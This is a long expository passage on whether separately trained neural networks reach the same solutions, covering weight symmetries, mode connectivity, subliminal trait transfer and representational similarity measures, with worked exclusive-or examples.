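Differences in weights are still poor evidence of different solutions, because the exact copies that symmetry creates multiply quickly as a layer grows. Consider n hidden units that use tanh, a squashing function with outputs between −1 and 1. They have n! orders. Since tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), reversing the signs of a unit's threshold and of all its incoming and outgoing weights also leaves the network's output unchanged. Each unit therefore has two forms, and the number of networks that compute exactly the same thing is

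n! × 2ⁿ

With two units, each solution has 8 versions, as both of Bland's solutions did. With ten units, each has 3,628,800 × 1,024 = 3,715,891,200. So even if a task had only one real solution for a ten-unit network, a thousand runs from random starts would almost certainly end at a thousand different points.

For many modern networks, the copies can't be counted. ReLU, a common alternative to tanh, leaves positive totals unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Doubling a ReLU unit's threshold and incoming weights doubles its output, and halving its outgoing weights cancels the change. The same works for any positive factor, so the copies form a continuous surface.

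Symmetry also affects the course of training. Dauphin and colleagues describe studies in which one network learned to imitate another. At first, the learner's hidden units all computed much the same thing, and progress stalled on a plateau around a saddle point until the units began to specialise. Because the units are interchangeable, the random start determines which unit takes which role, which is one reason two seeds produce different orderings of the units.

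### Walking from one solution to another

To find out whether two solutions are separate, one can move from one to the other and watch the loss. The simplest route is a straight line, along which every point is a weighted average, or blend, of the two sets of weights. Writing L for the loss and θ_A and θ_B for the two solutions, the *barrier* between them is the furthest that the loss of a blend rises above the same blend of the two losses:

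barrier = max over λ from 0 to 1 of [ L(λθ_A + (1 − λ)θ_B) − λL(θ_A) − (1 − λ)L(θ_B) ]

Researchers call two solutions *linearly mode connected* when this barrier is close to zero.

A high barrier can separate two copies of the same network. One example is network A, which computes "OR but not AND", and a copy with its hidden units swapped. Halfway between their weights, both hidden units are the same average of OR and AND, and their outgoing weights, 14 and −15, average to −0.5 each. The output is then close to 0 for all four inputs, and the loss is about 2, twice that of a network that always answers 0.5. Undoing the swap makes the two sets of weights identical, which removes the barrier.

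Garipov and colleagues and Draxler and colleagues showed in 2018 that bent or curved paths of nearly constant loss connect separately trained networks, according to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025). In its broader sense, *mode connectivity* covers these paths as well as straight ones.

Networks A and B show how spare units can open such a path. With only two hidden units, Bland found no path through solutions from one to the other. Now suppose the network has four hidden units. Place A's two units in the first two positions, and give the other two outgoing weights of zero so that they have no effect. The path has two stages:

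- Change the incoming weights and thresholds of the two idle units, step by step, to those of B. The output does not change, because nothing these units do reaches it.
- Fade out the outgoing weights of A's units while fading in those of B's units, at the same rate.

During the second stage, the total that reaches the output unit is always a weighted average of A's total and B's total. Both totals are at least 7.7 when the right answer is 1 and at most −5.9 when it is 0, so any average of them also has the correct sign. The loss stays below 0.00002 along the whole path. Rumelhart and colleagues had this kind of route around a barrier in mind.

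A and B remain different solutions even though the path connects them. At one end the network has learned "the total is one" and at the other "the two differ", so its output when x and y are both 0.5 changes from 1 to 0 along the path. The loss stays low throughout because it is measured only on the four training inputs.

### Matching units before averaging

In 2021, Entezari and colleagues made the stronger conjecture that a *straight* line of low loss connects any two solutions that stochastic gradient descent finds, once the hidden units of one network are suitably reordered. If so, all of its solutions would lie in a single valley after such reordering.

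Benzing, Schug and colleagues (2022), in *Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them*, tested this by matching the units of two networks by activity. They recorded how strongly each unit responded to a set of inputs and scored every pair of units, one from each network, by the similarity of their responses. They then used a standard algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total score in each layer, reordered one network's units to match the other's, and measured the loss along the straight line between the two networks' weights.

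In fully connected networks, where each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, matching greatly reduced the barrier, and removed it when the layers were wide enough. Width probably helps because a wider layer is more likely to contain a close match for any given unit. A barrier remained in narrow networks, but Benzing and colleagues could not rule out that a better ordering would have removed it, because there are too many orderings to try them all.

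They then applied the ordering they had found after training to the same two networks in their random, untrained state. With this reordering, the average of the two untrained networks classified pictures of clothing significantly better than chance, so the networks already lay in a common valley before training began.

Convolutional networks, which scan an image with small filters, behaved differently. Their starting weights did not seem to share a valley, and a noticeable barrier usually remained after training, even in wide networks. The barrier was larger when the learning rate was high, so training these networks in bigger steps seems to lead to more separate valleys and more varied solutions.

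Ainsworth and colleagues developed similar matching methods at the same time. Benzing and colleagues report that Ainsworth's group found a barrier that shrank as the network got wider in a more complex image network, and a small artificial example in which no reordering connects two solutions. The conjecture therefore doesn't hold for every network, though it does for some wide ones.

### Does this hold for transformers?

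Reordering units is not enough to match transformers, the networks behind today's language models, partly because they have more symmetries. A transformer keeps a running list of numbers for each word or image patch, and every layer reads from this list and adds to it. The list can be pictured as an arrow in space, which a normalising step rescales to a standard length before each reading. Rotating the arrow doesn't change its length, so one can rotate it throughout the network, adjust the weights that read from it and write to it, and get exactly the same outputs.

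Theus and colleagues matched pairs of small transformers by reordering their units and rotating their internal vectors, which doesn't change what either network computes. They first chose the ordering and rotation that made the two sets of weights as similar as possible. Then they adjusted the ordering and rotation by gradient descent to lower the loss of networks made by blending the two sets of weights in roughly equal parts.

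For image transformers trained from different seeds on a standard set of small photographs, the barrier fell from 1.69 to 0.45 with reordering alone, and to zero with both reordering and rotation. For two small GPT-2-style language models, it fell from 4.35 to 1.58 with reordering and to 0.41 with rotation. Almost all of the improvement over the initial match came from small corrections to the rotation.

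In *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*, Li and Shen (2026) extended the method to much larger models by transforming both networks instead of one. Pythia and OLMo are families of openly available language models, and the number after each name is how many weights the model has.

| Pair of networks | Barrier before matching | Barrier after matching |
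|---|---|---|
| Small image transformers (Theus and colleagues) | 1.69 | 0.00 |
| Small GPT-2-style models (Theus and colleagues) | 4.35 | 0.41 |
| Pythia, 160 million (Li and Shen) | 6.28 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 6.9 billion (Li and Shen) | 3.74 | 0.18 |
| OLMo, 7 billion (Li and Shen) | 8.10 | 1.53 |

In the language models, a barrier of b means that the worst blend lowers the probability of the correct next piece of text by a factor of eᵇ, on a geometric average. That factor is 1.2 for the larger Pythia pair and 4.6 for the OLMo pair. The models in the two pairs are about the same size, so size alone doesn't determine whether a low-loss path exists. Li and Shen suggest that the training data, the initialisation and the course of training also matter.

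The low figures for Pythia make the result look somewhat better than it is. Li and Shen trained the matching on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and measured the barrier on other articles from the same collection. They used perplexity, a standard score for language models that is lower when a model predicts text better. The two original 6.9-billion-weight models scored about 13, but a blend only a tenth of the way along the line between them scored 9.7. Because this blend beat both originals, the matching had probably tuned it to this kind of text. Perplexity then rises to 15.7 at the midpoint, which is 1.6 times the score of that blend but only 1.2 times the score of the originals.

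Blending also weakens abilities that the loss on WikiText does not measure. On a set of school science questions, a one-billion-weight Pythia model scored 84 per cent, the unmatched blend 36 and the matched blend 64. On another set, the original scored 57 per cent and the matched blend 37. Li and Shen infer that networks converge to functionally similar solutions in one connected region, but their results are stronger evidence that the solutions are connected than that they are functionally similar.

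The Pythia pairs are also not a clean test of random seeds, because one model in each pair learned from a large text collection and the other from the same collection without its duplicates. The small models of Theus and colleagues shared the same design and data, so they come closer to isolating chance. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity*, a 2026 paper on the role of the training method, describes a similar pattern across the field, in which straight paths between models typically fail on the raw weights but often appear after accounting for symmetry.

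### When two runs part company

All these pairs had finished training. To find out when runs separate, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained an image network up to some point, copied it, and changed one copy slightly. They then trained both copies on the same images in the same order, with every other random choice also identical, so any difference at the end had to come from that one change.

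At the start of training, changing a single weight was enough to produce a large barrier between the two trained networks. By 0.5 per cent of the way through training, the same small changes had much less effect. By the halfway point, only a very large disturbance, about a tenth of the size of the initial random weights, still caused a barrier. Wider and shallower networks and networks whose learning rate rose more slowly at the beginning were more stable, but even combining the two approaches did not remove the early sensitivity.

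In a simple chaotic system, a small difference grows exponentially. Despite the paper's title, neither the distance between the twins' weights nor the barrier between them grew exponentially.

Reordering the units of one twin did not lower the barrier at all. Kwok and colleagues conclude that the twins had probably learned different functions, not the same function with the units in a different order. They accept that a better matching method might find a lower path. Something similar happened with transformers, where rotation removed a barrier that reordering alone had left. But the twins' internal activity also differed more when the barrier was higher, by a measure that does not depend on the order of the units.

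A network becomes steadier as it trains, and it also starts out steadier if it has already been trained on something else. When Kwok and colleagues took image networks trained on one task and trained them further on another, it took larger disturbances to separate the twins. Language models did not always follow this pattern. For BERT, an earlier language model, the version with the longest initial training had the largest barriers on two of the five tasks. Earlier training usually commits a network to a valley, but it can also make the network easier to disturb when the task changes.

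Two almost identical initialisations can lead to different solutions, so knowing roughly where a network starts is not enough to predict which one it will reach. Much of the outcome is decided during the sensitive period, in the first fraction of a per cent of training, when the order of the examples or a tiny error in one weight can change which solution the network reaches.

### A trait that travels between relatives

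A shared starting point can still matter after two models have diverged. Cloud and colleagues (2025) trained one language model, the student, on data produced by another, the teacher. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they gave the teacher a trait, such as an obsession with cats, and asked it to continue sequences of numbers. The numbers contained no mention of cats, but the student trained on them sometimes acquired the obsession, naming the cat as its favourite animal and making cat puns. Cloud and colleagues reported that the trait passed only between models with the same starting point.

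The algebra of one small training step suggests why the starting point matters. Suppose the teacher and student both begin with weights θ₀, and the teacher has since moved a small distance Δ. For a given input, let the matrix J record how much each output changes as each weight changes. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. If the student takes one step of gradient descent to reduce half the squared difference, with learning rate α, its weights move by αJᵀJΔ. The part of this movement that points towards the teacher is proportional to

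Δ · (αJᵀJΔ) = α|JΔ|²

which is never negative. Whatever the input is about, imitating the teacher's output cannot move the student's weights away from the teacher's, at least for small steps. If the student had started from other weights, Δ would no longer describe the difference between the two models and the argument would fail. In effect, the shared start gives both models the same coordinates, so a change in one has a counterpart in the other.

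The algebra does not show that the student will move far enough to acquire a trait. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a method of further training that freezes a model's weights and trains a small addition to them. If that is right, the transfer depends on the training method as well as on a shared starting point. Researchers have observed the transfer in several families of models, including OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, but OpenAI does not disclose how its service does this further training.

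### What "a different optimum" can still mean

Two solutions count as separate if a barrier remains on the straight line between them after the best available matching has accounted for symmetry. Narrow fully connected networks, convolutional networks trained with large steps, and the OLMo pair all meet this test so far. A better matching method could change these results, since small image transformers would also have met the test before 2025.

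By a stricter standard, two solutions are separate only if no path of low loss, straight or curved, connects them. Networks A and B meet this standard until they gain two spare hidden units. Kwok and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work suggesting that curved paths connect most or all of the minima in large networks. Describing solutions as isolated valleys is therefore most accurate for the smallest networks.

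Solutions can also behave differently without being separate. In *Neural Thickets*, Gan and Isola randomly changed the weights of pretrained large language models. Many of the altered models were specialists, some better at mathematics and others at different tasks, though their weights stayed close together. Such specialists were so rare around small or briefly trained models that a random search would hardly ever find one. Around large, well-trained models, they were common enough that picking the best of many random changes and having the chosen models vote was competitive with standard methods of further training.

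If brains resemble large networks in this respect, two people who think differently may be in distant parts of one connected region rather than in separate valleys. They could still remain different for life, because gradient descent moves only where the loss slopes, and a path of constant low loss has no slope along it. Nothing pushes a learner that already does well towards another good solution, even if there is no barrier between them.

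## How can the representations of two differently wired systems be compared?

Pairing up hidden units one by one works only for networks of the same design. It doesn't work for networks with different numbers of units, or for two people, because no neuron in one brain has an exact counterpart in the other. Philosophers were arguing about this problem in the early 1990s, when a theory of concepts inspired by neural networks seemed to depend on solving it.

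### A dispute about shared concepts

The philosopher Paul Churchland held that the content of a concept is its position in a space of neural activity. Each neuron is one axis of the space, and each pattern of activity is a point in it. Concepts with similar contents lie close together, so "dog" is nearer to "wolf" than to "lightbulb". Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, list findings that this view explains, such as that people recognise a word faster just after seeing a related one.

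Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that the theory gives no way to tell when two people's spaces are the same. In their view, the spaces can be the same only if their axes stand for the same properties, so if one person's space has an axis for fierceness, the other's must too. But deciding whether two axes stand for the same property is the problem the theory was supposed to solve. Fodor and Lepore also argued that if the content of each thought depends on all of a person's other thoughts, communication and language learning become impossible.

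Laakso and Cottrell accepted that concepts get their meaning from their relations to one another, but denied that comparing two systems requires matching their axes. They gave both systems the same inputs, recorded the pattern of activity for each input, and measured the distance between every pair of patterns within each system. With m inputs, each system has m(m − 1)/2 distances, so the two lists can be correlated even if one system has three units and the other has ten. The correlation measures how similar the two arrangements of patterns are.

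### The colour experiment

Laakso and Cottrell tried the method on networks that sorted 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The data recorded the light from each sample at 12 wavelengths. To imitate species with different senses, they encoded the samples in four ways: as decimals, as binary digits, as graded bumps of activity across several units, and as the sample's number in the list. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units and different random starting weights.

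Distances in one network correlated above 0.87 with those in another trained on the same encoding. The correlations stayed above 0.8 between networks trained on different encodings (decimal, binary and graded). Networks trained on serial numbers matched the others somewhat less well.

The result across encodings is weaker than it looks, because some of the encodings were alike before any training. Distances between samples in the decimal encoding had a correlation of nearly 1 with those in the graded encoding, and distances in the binary encoding had a correlation of about 0.6 with both. The serial numbers were almost unrelated to the other encodings, but they came from a list sorted by colour, so a sample's number partly indicated its category.

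A second experiment varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two hidden units failed to learn the task. Larger networks trained on the same encoding had similar hidden distances whatever their size, with an average correlation of 0.93. These distances correlated only weakly with the input distances (0.23 for decimals and 0.33 for serial numbers), so the networks were not simply copying their inputs. But the correlation between decimal and serial-number networks was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell put down to shorter training. The experiments are therefore good evidence that networks with different random starts and sizes can arrive at similar distances on this task, but much weaker evidence about creatures with different senses.

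The task also accounts for some of the agreement. A network that sorts colours correctly tends to place samples of the same colour closer together than samples of different colours. Two networks that do this will have correlated distances even if they arrange the shades of red quite differently.

### Does the same arrangement mean the same content?

Churchland called this work a decisive answer to the challenge. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that it answers a different question, because the axes of a neural space stand for neurons, whereas the axes of a space of meanings stand for properties. Explaining how creatures with different numbers of neurons can be in similar brain states does not show that those states have similar contents. Churchland would also need to argue that states with similar neural activity have similar contents.

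In one of their examples, one person places rocks on three axes, from hard to soft, black to white and heavy to light. A second person agrees on all three but also has an axis for being alive, and thinks rocks are much more alive than turtles. The two people's concepts of a rock seem very different, even though they agree on every axis they share.

This example is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion that one can compare two spaces by finding the smaller one inside the larger. It is a weaker objection to Laakso and Cottrell, who compare the whole pattern of distances. If the second person's belief is reflected in neural activity at all, it should move "rock" closer to the animals, which would change those distances.

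Fodor and Lepore also doubted that similarity of content could replace sameness of content. People explain an action by citing what someone wanted and their belief that the action would get it. The explanation fails if the thing wanted and the thing obtained are merely similar, as a zircon is similar to a diamond. Any two things are similar in some respect, and it can matter which. A correlation of 0.87 doesn't show in what respect two networks are alike, and no particular score marks the point at which they share a concept.

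The method also depends on the experimenter knowing which input produced each pattern. The distances alone don't connect a pattern with red things in the world. They also don't show whether two people's experiences of red feel alike, a question Laakso and Cottrell set aside at the start. These limits matter less for the study of cognitive diversity because the aim there is to find out how similar two systems are, which the method can measure.

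### Distances between the two exclusive-or networks

Neuroscientists cannot directly match a model's units to electrodes or to the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures. In *Representational similarity analysis* (2008), Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini therefore proposed comparing the distances between each system's responses to different inputs. A table of these distances shows which distinctions between inputs a system emphasises and which it plays down, as Nili, Wingfield and colleagues explain in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (2014). The method, known as RSA, is now widely used and can compare people, species, models and brain regions.

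Networks A and B, the two solutions to exclusive-or, are small enough to compare by hand. Network A's hidden units compute OR and AND, and network B's compute "x but not y" and "y but not x". Four inputs make six pairs:

| Pair of inputs | Distance in A | Distance in B |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 01 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 00 and 11 | √2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | √2 |
| 01 and 11 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and 11 | 1 | 1 |

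Both lists have a mean of about 0.902, and in both the squares add up to 6. The products of matching entries add up to 4. The correlation is therefore

r = (4 − 6 × 0.902²) / (6 − 6 × 0.902²) ≈ −0.79

Both networks do the task perfectly, yet their distances are strongly negatively correlated. Swapping A's two hidden units changes its weights but not its distances, so the distances in the original and swapped versions have a correlation of 1.

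The figure of −0.79 depends partly on the distance measure. It becomes −1 with squared distances or with a rank correlation. The direction of the disagreement is the same, but a score means little unless the researcher also reports these choices.

### Four other measures

*Canonical correlation analysis* (CCA) looks for what two systems have in common by finding a weighted sum of each system's units such that the two sums are as highly correlated as possible across the inputs. It then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* (2018) recommends CCA for networks because reversible linear changes to a layer don't affect the result, and the next layer usually begins with a linear change anyway.

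In network A, the first unit minus the second gives the right answers for the four inputs (0, 1, 1, 0). In network B, the sum of the two units gives the same numbers, so the first correlation is 1. The remaining information in A is the number of inputs that are on, while in B it is which input is on when only one is. These have a correlation of 0, so the two networks share only the right answers.

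*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares whole arrangements, as RSA does. Kornblith and colleagues proposed it for neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Put one system's activity in a table X, with a row for each input and a column for each unit, and subtract each column's mean. Do the same for the other system to get Y. The linear version, as *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) gives it, is

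CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ means the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For networks A and B, every entry of XᵀY is 0.25 or −0.25, so the top line is 0.25. Each factor on the bottom line is √1.25, which makes CKA 0.25/1.25 = 0.2. The score runs from 0 to 1 and can never be negative, so 0.2 is low.

*Nearest-neighbour overlap* is the share of each input's closest neighbours that both systems have in common. It ignores how distant inputs are arranged. The nearest neighbour of 01 is 10 in network A, while 00 and 11 tie for nearest in network B. None of the four inputs has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the overlap is 0.

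*Stitching* tests whether one system can use the other's activity. The researcher feeds the hidden activity of one network into the later layers of another, usually through a small trained linear layer. If we connect A's hidden units directly to B's output unit, the hybrid computes OR and gets the input 11 wrong. But if a connecting layer subtracts A's second unit from its first and sends the result to one input of B's output unit and nothing to the other, the hybrid gets all four answers right. A similar connection works from B to A.

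| Measure | Changes that it ignores | Result for A and B |
|---|---|---|
| RSA, by correlation of distances | Shifting, rotating, reflecting or evenly scaling all the patterns | −0.79 |
| Linear CKA | The same changes | 0.2 |
| Nearest-neighbour overlap | The same changes, and any other that keeps the nearest neighbours | 0 |
| CCA | Any reversible linear change, including uneven stretching | 1 and 0 |
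| Stitching, with a linear connection | Any reversible linear change, and anything the receiving network does not need | No errors |

The results range from complete opposition to a perfect match because the methods measure different properties. Stitching shows that each network contains the information the other uses, but the distances show that the two networks organise it differently.

In The Transmitter's *Mind over metrics*, the neuroscientist Alex Williams draws a similar distinction between measures of prediction and measures of geometry. Prediction can work better in one direction than in the other. Network A's two units perfectly predict a single unit that holds the right answer, but that unit accounts for only a third of the variation in A's units.

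A similarity measure that ignores more differences between representations is not always better or worse. Rescaling a single ReLU unit in a way that leaves the network's outputs unchanged alters the distances between the representations of different inputs, and therefore RSA and CKA, but not CCA. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) argues that a quantity that changes while a network's function stays the same is a property of the particular weights, not of the function. Researchers can still study such a quantity, but they have to show that it is stable across seeds before generalizing from it.

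### When the inputs have a symmetry

Some differences in distance come from a symmetry of the inputs. Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth (2026) illustrate this in *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* with four neurons that respond to directions on a circle. The neurons' preferred directions are spaced 90 degrees apart. Each neuron responds less as the stimulus turns away from its preferred direction, and stops responding at 90 degrees.

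If the neurons' favourite directions are north, east, south and west, each of these directions activates one neuron, and all the patterns are equally far apart. If we turn the favourites by 45 degrees, each of the four directions activates two neurons. North and east now share a neuron, so their patterns are closer together than those of north and south. A linear readout can recover the direction perfectly in both cases. No direction is special, so the choice of favourites makes no difference to the task, but it changes the distances between the patterns.

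Networks A and B are related in the same way. If we reverse the second input of network A, its AND unit computes "x but not y", and its OR unit computes "x or not y", which is the opposite of "y but not x". The hidden units then match B's, except that one is reversed. Reversing one input of exclusive-or also reverses the correct answer, so the output must be reversed too. Anyone who treats 0 and 1 as interchangeable labels could therefore count these two solutions as one, even though they looked the most clearly different.

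Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth's argument applies only to tasks that respect the symmetry. Suppose we add a second output that detects when both inputs are on. Network A's AND unit already computes this. Network B gives 00 and 11 the same hidden state, so its hidden layer would have to change. A difference that doesn't affect performance on one task can therefore determine how easily a system learns the next.

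### How scores mislead

Two systems can get a high similarity score because of the inputs chosen for the test. *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis* (Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues, 2022) describes one imaginary system that responds only to the shininess of objects and another that responds only to their shape. If the shiny objects in the test are balloons and light bulbs, which are also round, the distances between objects will be similar in the two systems even though they respond to different properties.

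The researchers then built an extreme case by adding one pixel to each photograph in a standard collection. The pixel's position indicated what the photograph showed, and categories that a normal network represents as similar had pixels close together. Networks trained on these images classified them perfectly but did little better than guessing when the pixel was missing. The similarity score between one of these networks and a normal network was about as high as the score between two normal networks when the images included the pixel, but low when they didn't.

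Networks that relied on a small patch also matched recordings from the object-recognition area of macaque brains as well as normal networks did. In that experiment, the researchers had fitted the patch positions to the macaque data. For a comparison with human brains, they instead placed the pixels for related categories, such as human faces and human bodies, near each other, and the one-pixel networks again scored as well as normal ones. The score fell when they placed the pixels at random.

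Dujmović and colleagues show that a match alone is not enough to tell which features two systems use. They do not claim that hidden confounds explain earlier matches between networks and brains. They recommend testing on more varied inputs, including ones for which rival explanations predict different distances.

Scores are also misleading when there are too few inputs for the number of units. CCA is the most vulnerable because it allows so many changes. With four inputs, the activity of three hidden units is usually enough to reproduce any pattern of values across the inputs, once the means are removed. Any two such networks then get a perfect score, whatever they have learned. Yao and colleagues cite a general result from Kornblith's team that no measure that ignores all reversible linear changes can tell two systems apart when each has at least as many units as there are inputs and its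 activity patterns for those inputs are linearly independent.

CKA has a milder version of the problem. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) warns that the usual way of estimating it can inflate scores in small samples. The reason is that random patterns in a space with many dimensions are all about equally far apart, so two unrelated systems have similar tables of distances. If two systems each have p units and their activity is pure noise, their expected CKA on n inputs is roughly

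p / (p + n)

For two unrelated random representations with 1,000 units each, the linear CKA score is about 0.91 on 100 inputs and about 0.09 on 10,000. An unbiased version of CKA corrects for this, and comparisons of large models need a correction of this kind before a high score counts as agreement.

Measures can disagree even with plenty of inputs. Kornblith and colleagues found that CKA revealed consistent relationships between the layers of image networks trained from different random starts, while CCA and linear regression did not. The choice of measure matters less in other cases. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics* reports that CKA and a variant of CCA both grouped recurrent networks (which feed their activity back into themselves) according to their design.

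Well over 30 measures are in use, according to a review that Williams cites, though many are closely related. For example, RSA and CKA are equivalent if RSA includes a step that subtracts the mean. Williams advises researchers to report several measures that capture different things.

How hard a feature is to learn can distort the comparison too. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) compares many small networks, each trained to report two features of its input. Networks that report the same two features should be the most alike, followed by those with one feature in common. The RSA scores differed substantially from this pattern, because a feature's share of a network's activity depends on how hard the feature is to learn as well as on its use in the task.

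A high score between two networks can also reflect more than their having learned the same task. In the networks without squashing functions that Braun and colleagues studied, the task does not fix the distances, even if the network must also cope with noisy inputs or do well on new examples. But a network that must keep working when noise disturbs its *weights* has much less freedom. Large hidden activity amplifies errors in the outgoing weights, and large outgoing weights amplify errors in the hidden activity, so a robust network has to keep both small. In the most robust solutions, the task and its data determine all the distances. Similar distances in separately trained networks may therefore result from a shared pressure towards small or robust weights, in addition to the shared task.

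## Do networks that differ only in their random start learn the same representations?

Networks A and B both solve exclusive-or but represent the same inputs differently. They came from a survey of the whole landscape, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces such pairs. To find out, researchers train one design several times from different random weights and compare the results. Most of this work has used networks that recognise objects in photographs, and the answers have depended heavily on what the researchers counted as "the same".

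### Looking for matching units

In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) trained four networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. The networks were modelled on AlexNet, an image network whose first five layers are convolutional. They were almost equally accurate, classifying between 58.65 and 58.84 per cent of new photographs correctly.

The researchers recorded how strongly each unit responded to the new photographs, then correlated every unit in one network with every unit in the same layer of another. Some units had nearly perfect counterparts, but others had no counterpart correlated above 0.5. These unmatched units made up 17 per cent of the first layer, 37 per cent of the second, 63 per cent of the third, 92 per cent of the fourth and 75 per cent of the fifth.

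A unit may have no closely correlated partner in the other network even when the two layers hold the same information. If each unit in one network were an equal mixture of four uncorrelated units in the other, for example, no correlation between single units would exceed 0.5. Li and colleagues therefore also tried to predict each unit from a weighted sum of units in the other network. This worked fairly well in the first two layers, where an average of 4.7 and 2.5 units respectively were enough. In the later layers the predictions were poor even when they used every unit, and Li and colleagues did not know whether the networks really differed there or the fitting had gone wrong.

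Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, looked for matching groups of units instead. Their method starts with all the units in one layer of each network. It tries to reproduce each unit as a weighted sum of the other network's remaining units, deletes any it cannot reproduce within a set error, and repeats until every remaining unit can be reproduced. The score is the share of units that remain. The researchers trained five networks for each experiment, using several designs and two collections of photographs.

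In most convolutional layers few units remained, and in the deepest networks almost none did. Agreement was higher in layers near the input and in some layers near the output. Wang and colleagues attributed this to the networks being trained on the same images and correct answers. They left open whether the networks had learned quite different representations or the measure was poor.

The exclusive-or networks suggest that the measure is at least severe. Network A's OR unit is on for three of the four inputs. The best weighted sum of B's units misses one of those three, an error of 58 per cent of the OR unit's length, and no weighted sum of B's units resembles A's AND unit. The method keeps or discards whole units and gives no credit for partial overlap, so with any tolerance below 58 per cent it deletes every unit and the score is 0, although both hidden layers contain the right answers.

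### Clusters that were not due to chance

*Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation* used a graded measure, a form of CCA that gives more weight to the patterns that account for more of a layer's activity. The researchers trained five networks on the correct labels for photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten categories. They trained another five on shuffled labels, using the same shuffle for all five, so these networks could only memorise the labels.

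The networks trained on correct labels and the memorisers both fitted their training images almost perfectly, and early layers were equally similar within each group. In later layers, the networks with correct labels were more alike than the memorisers. Two memorisers were no more similar to each other than a memoriser was to a network that had learned the correct labels. Networks trained on correct labels can all find the same regularities, whereas there are many ways to memorise an arbitrary list. Even so, the networks with correct labels were still well short of identical.

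Wider networks also learned more similar representations. In these comparisons, the distance between two networks' representations had a correlation of −0.96 with their accuracy on new images. Extra width could have produced both the similarity and the accuracy, so the correlation does not show that similarity makes networks more accurate.

The same researchers then trained 200 networks of one design, varying the random start and the learning rate. When they compared the eighth layer of every pair, the networks fell into five clusters, one of them very unlike the other four. The clusters corresponded to the learning rate, so the learning rate had separated the networks more than the random start had.

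Dong, Liu and Hu (2019), in *Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex*, measured how much of the variation in one network's next-to-last layer a weighted sum of another network's units could explain. For pairs that differed in their random start, the share was 63 to 88 per cent on CIFAR-10, depending on the network design, and 54 to 66 per cent on a similar collection with a hundred categories. The share was generally higher for deeper networks. Two networks can therefore have most of their variation in common even when hardly any unit in one has an exact match in the other.

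Dong and colleagues also explained why good performance alone does not guarantee fully matching representations. A network chooses the category with the highest score, so changes that preserve the order of the scores do not affect its answers. When the researchers trained one network towards a distorted version of another's representation, the explained variation was 51 per cent, lower than for any pair that differed only by chance.

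### Ten networks that agree about categories but not about images

*Individual differences among deep neural network models* (Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues, 2020) is the fullest study of the random start. They trained networks of two designs on CIFAR-10, ten with seven layers and ten with nine. The ten networks of each design received the same images in the same order and differed only in their starting weights. The nine-layer networks correctly classified 84.4 to 85.9 per cent of new images, and the seven-layer networks 77.6 to 79.0 per cent.

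Mehrer and colleagues then showed every network the same 1,000 new images, 100 from each category, and applied RSA. The images form 499,500 pairs, so RSA gave a list of 499,500 distances for each layer of each network. The researchers correlated the lists for all 45 pairs of networks and squared each correlation to get the share of variance the two lists had in common.

The lists were nearly the same in the first layer but differed more in deeper layers. Shared variance fell to 71 per cent in the seven-layer design and to 44 per cent in the last layer of the nine-layer design. These figures correspond to correlations of about 0.84 and 0.67. For comparison, the researchers trained more networks on separate sets of images from the same ten categories. Changing the random start reduced agreement about as much as replacing the training images.

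The networks disagreed mostly about individual images. The researchers averaged the hundred patterns in each category to find its centre, then compared the distances between the ten centres. On this measure the nine-layer networks shared 88 per cent of the variance, twice the figure for individual images. The centres of randomly chosen groups of images agreed much less, so averaging does not explain the gap. For distances between images of the same category, agreement fell with depth about as much as it did for the full list of distances. So two networks might agree on how far cats are from trucks but not on which cats are most alike. Training rewards a network for grouping cats together but does little to determine how it arranges them within the group.

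The 44 per cent figure depends partly on the distance measure. Mehrer and colleagues used one minus the correlation between two patterns, a common choice in neuroscience that can change when the patterns are rotated. With straight-line distance, shared variance in the same layer was 74 per cent, but this measure also reflects the overall strength of activity, which may hide finer differences. Agreement fell with depth under every distance measure they tried. It also fell in ten copies of AlexNet trained on ImageNet, where shared variance was 62 per cent in the layer with the least agreement and 84 per cent in the next-to-last layer.

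*Dropout*, a training method that switches off randomly chosen units at each step, made the networks more alike. When each unit had a 60 per cent chance of being switched off, shared variance in the last layer rose from 44 to 65 per cent. An 80 per cent chance was too high, and even the category centres began to differ between networks.

Agreement was highest after the first pass through the training images and declined as accuracy rose. This seems to contradict the CCA result that more accurate networks are more alike, but that result came from comparing finished networks of different widths, while Mehrer and colleagues followed networks of one width as they learned. The measures also differ, since uneven stretching of a representation can lower agreement under RSA but doesn't affect CCA.

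This result matters to neuroscientists who use networks as models of the brain, because a network that matches a brain recording well might have matched it worse with a different seed. Mehrer and colleagues recommend testing a group of networks, just as an experiment tests a group of participants.

### Adding on a clock face

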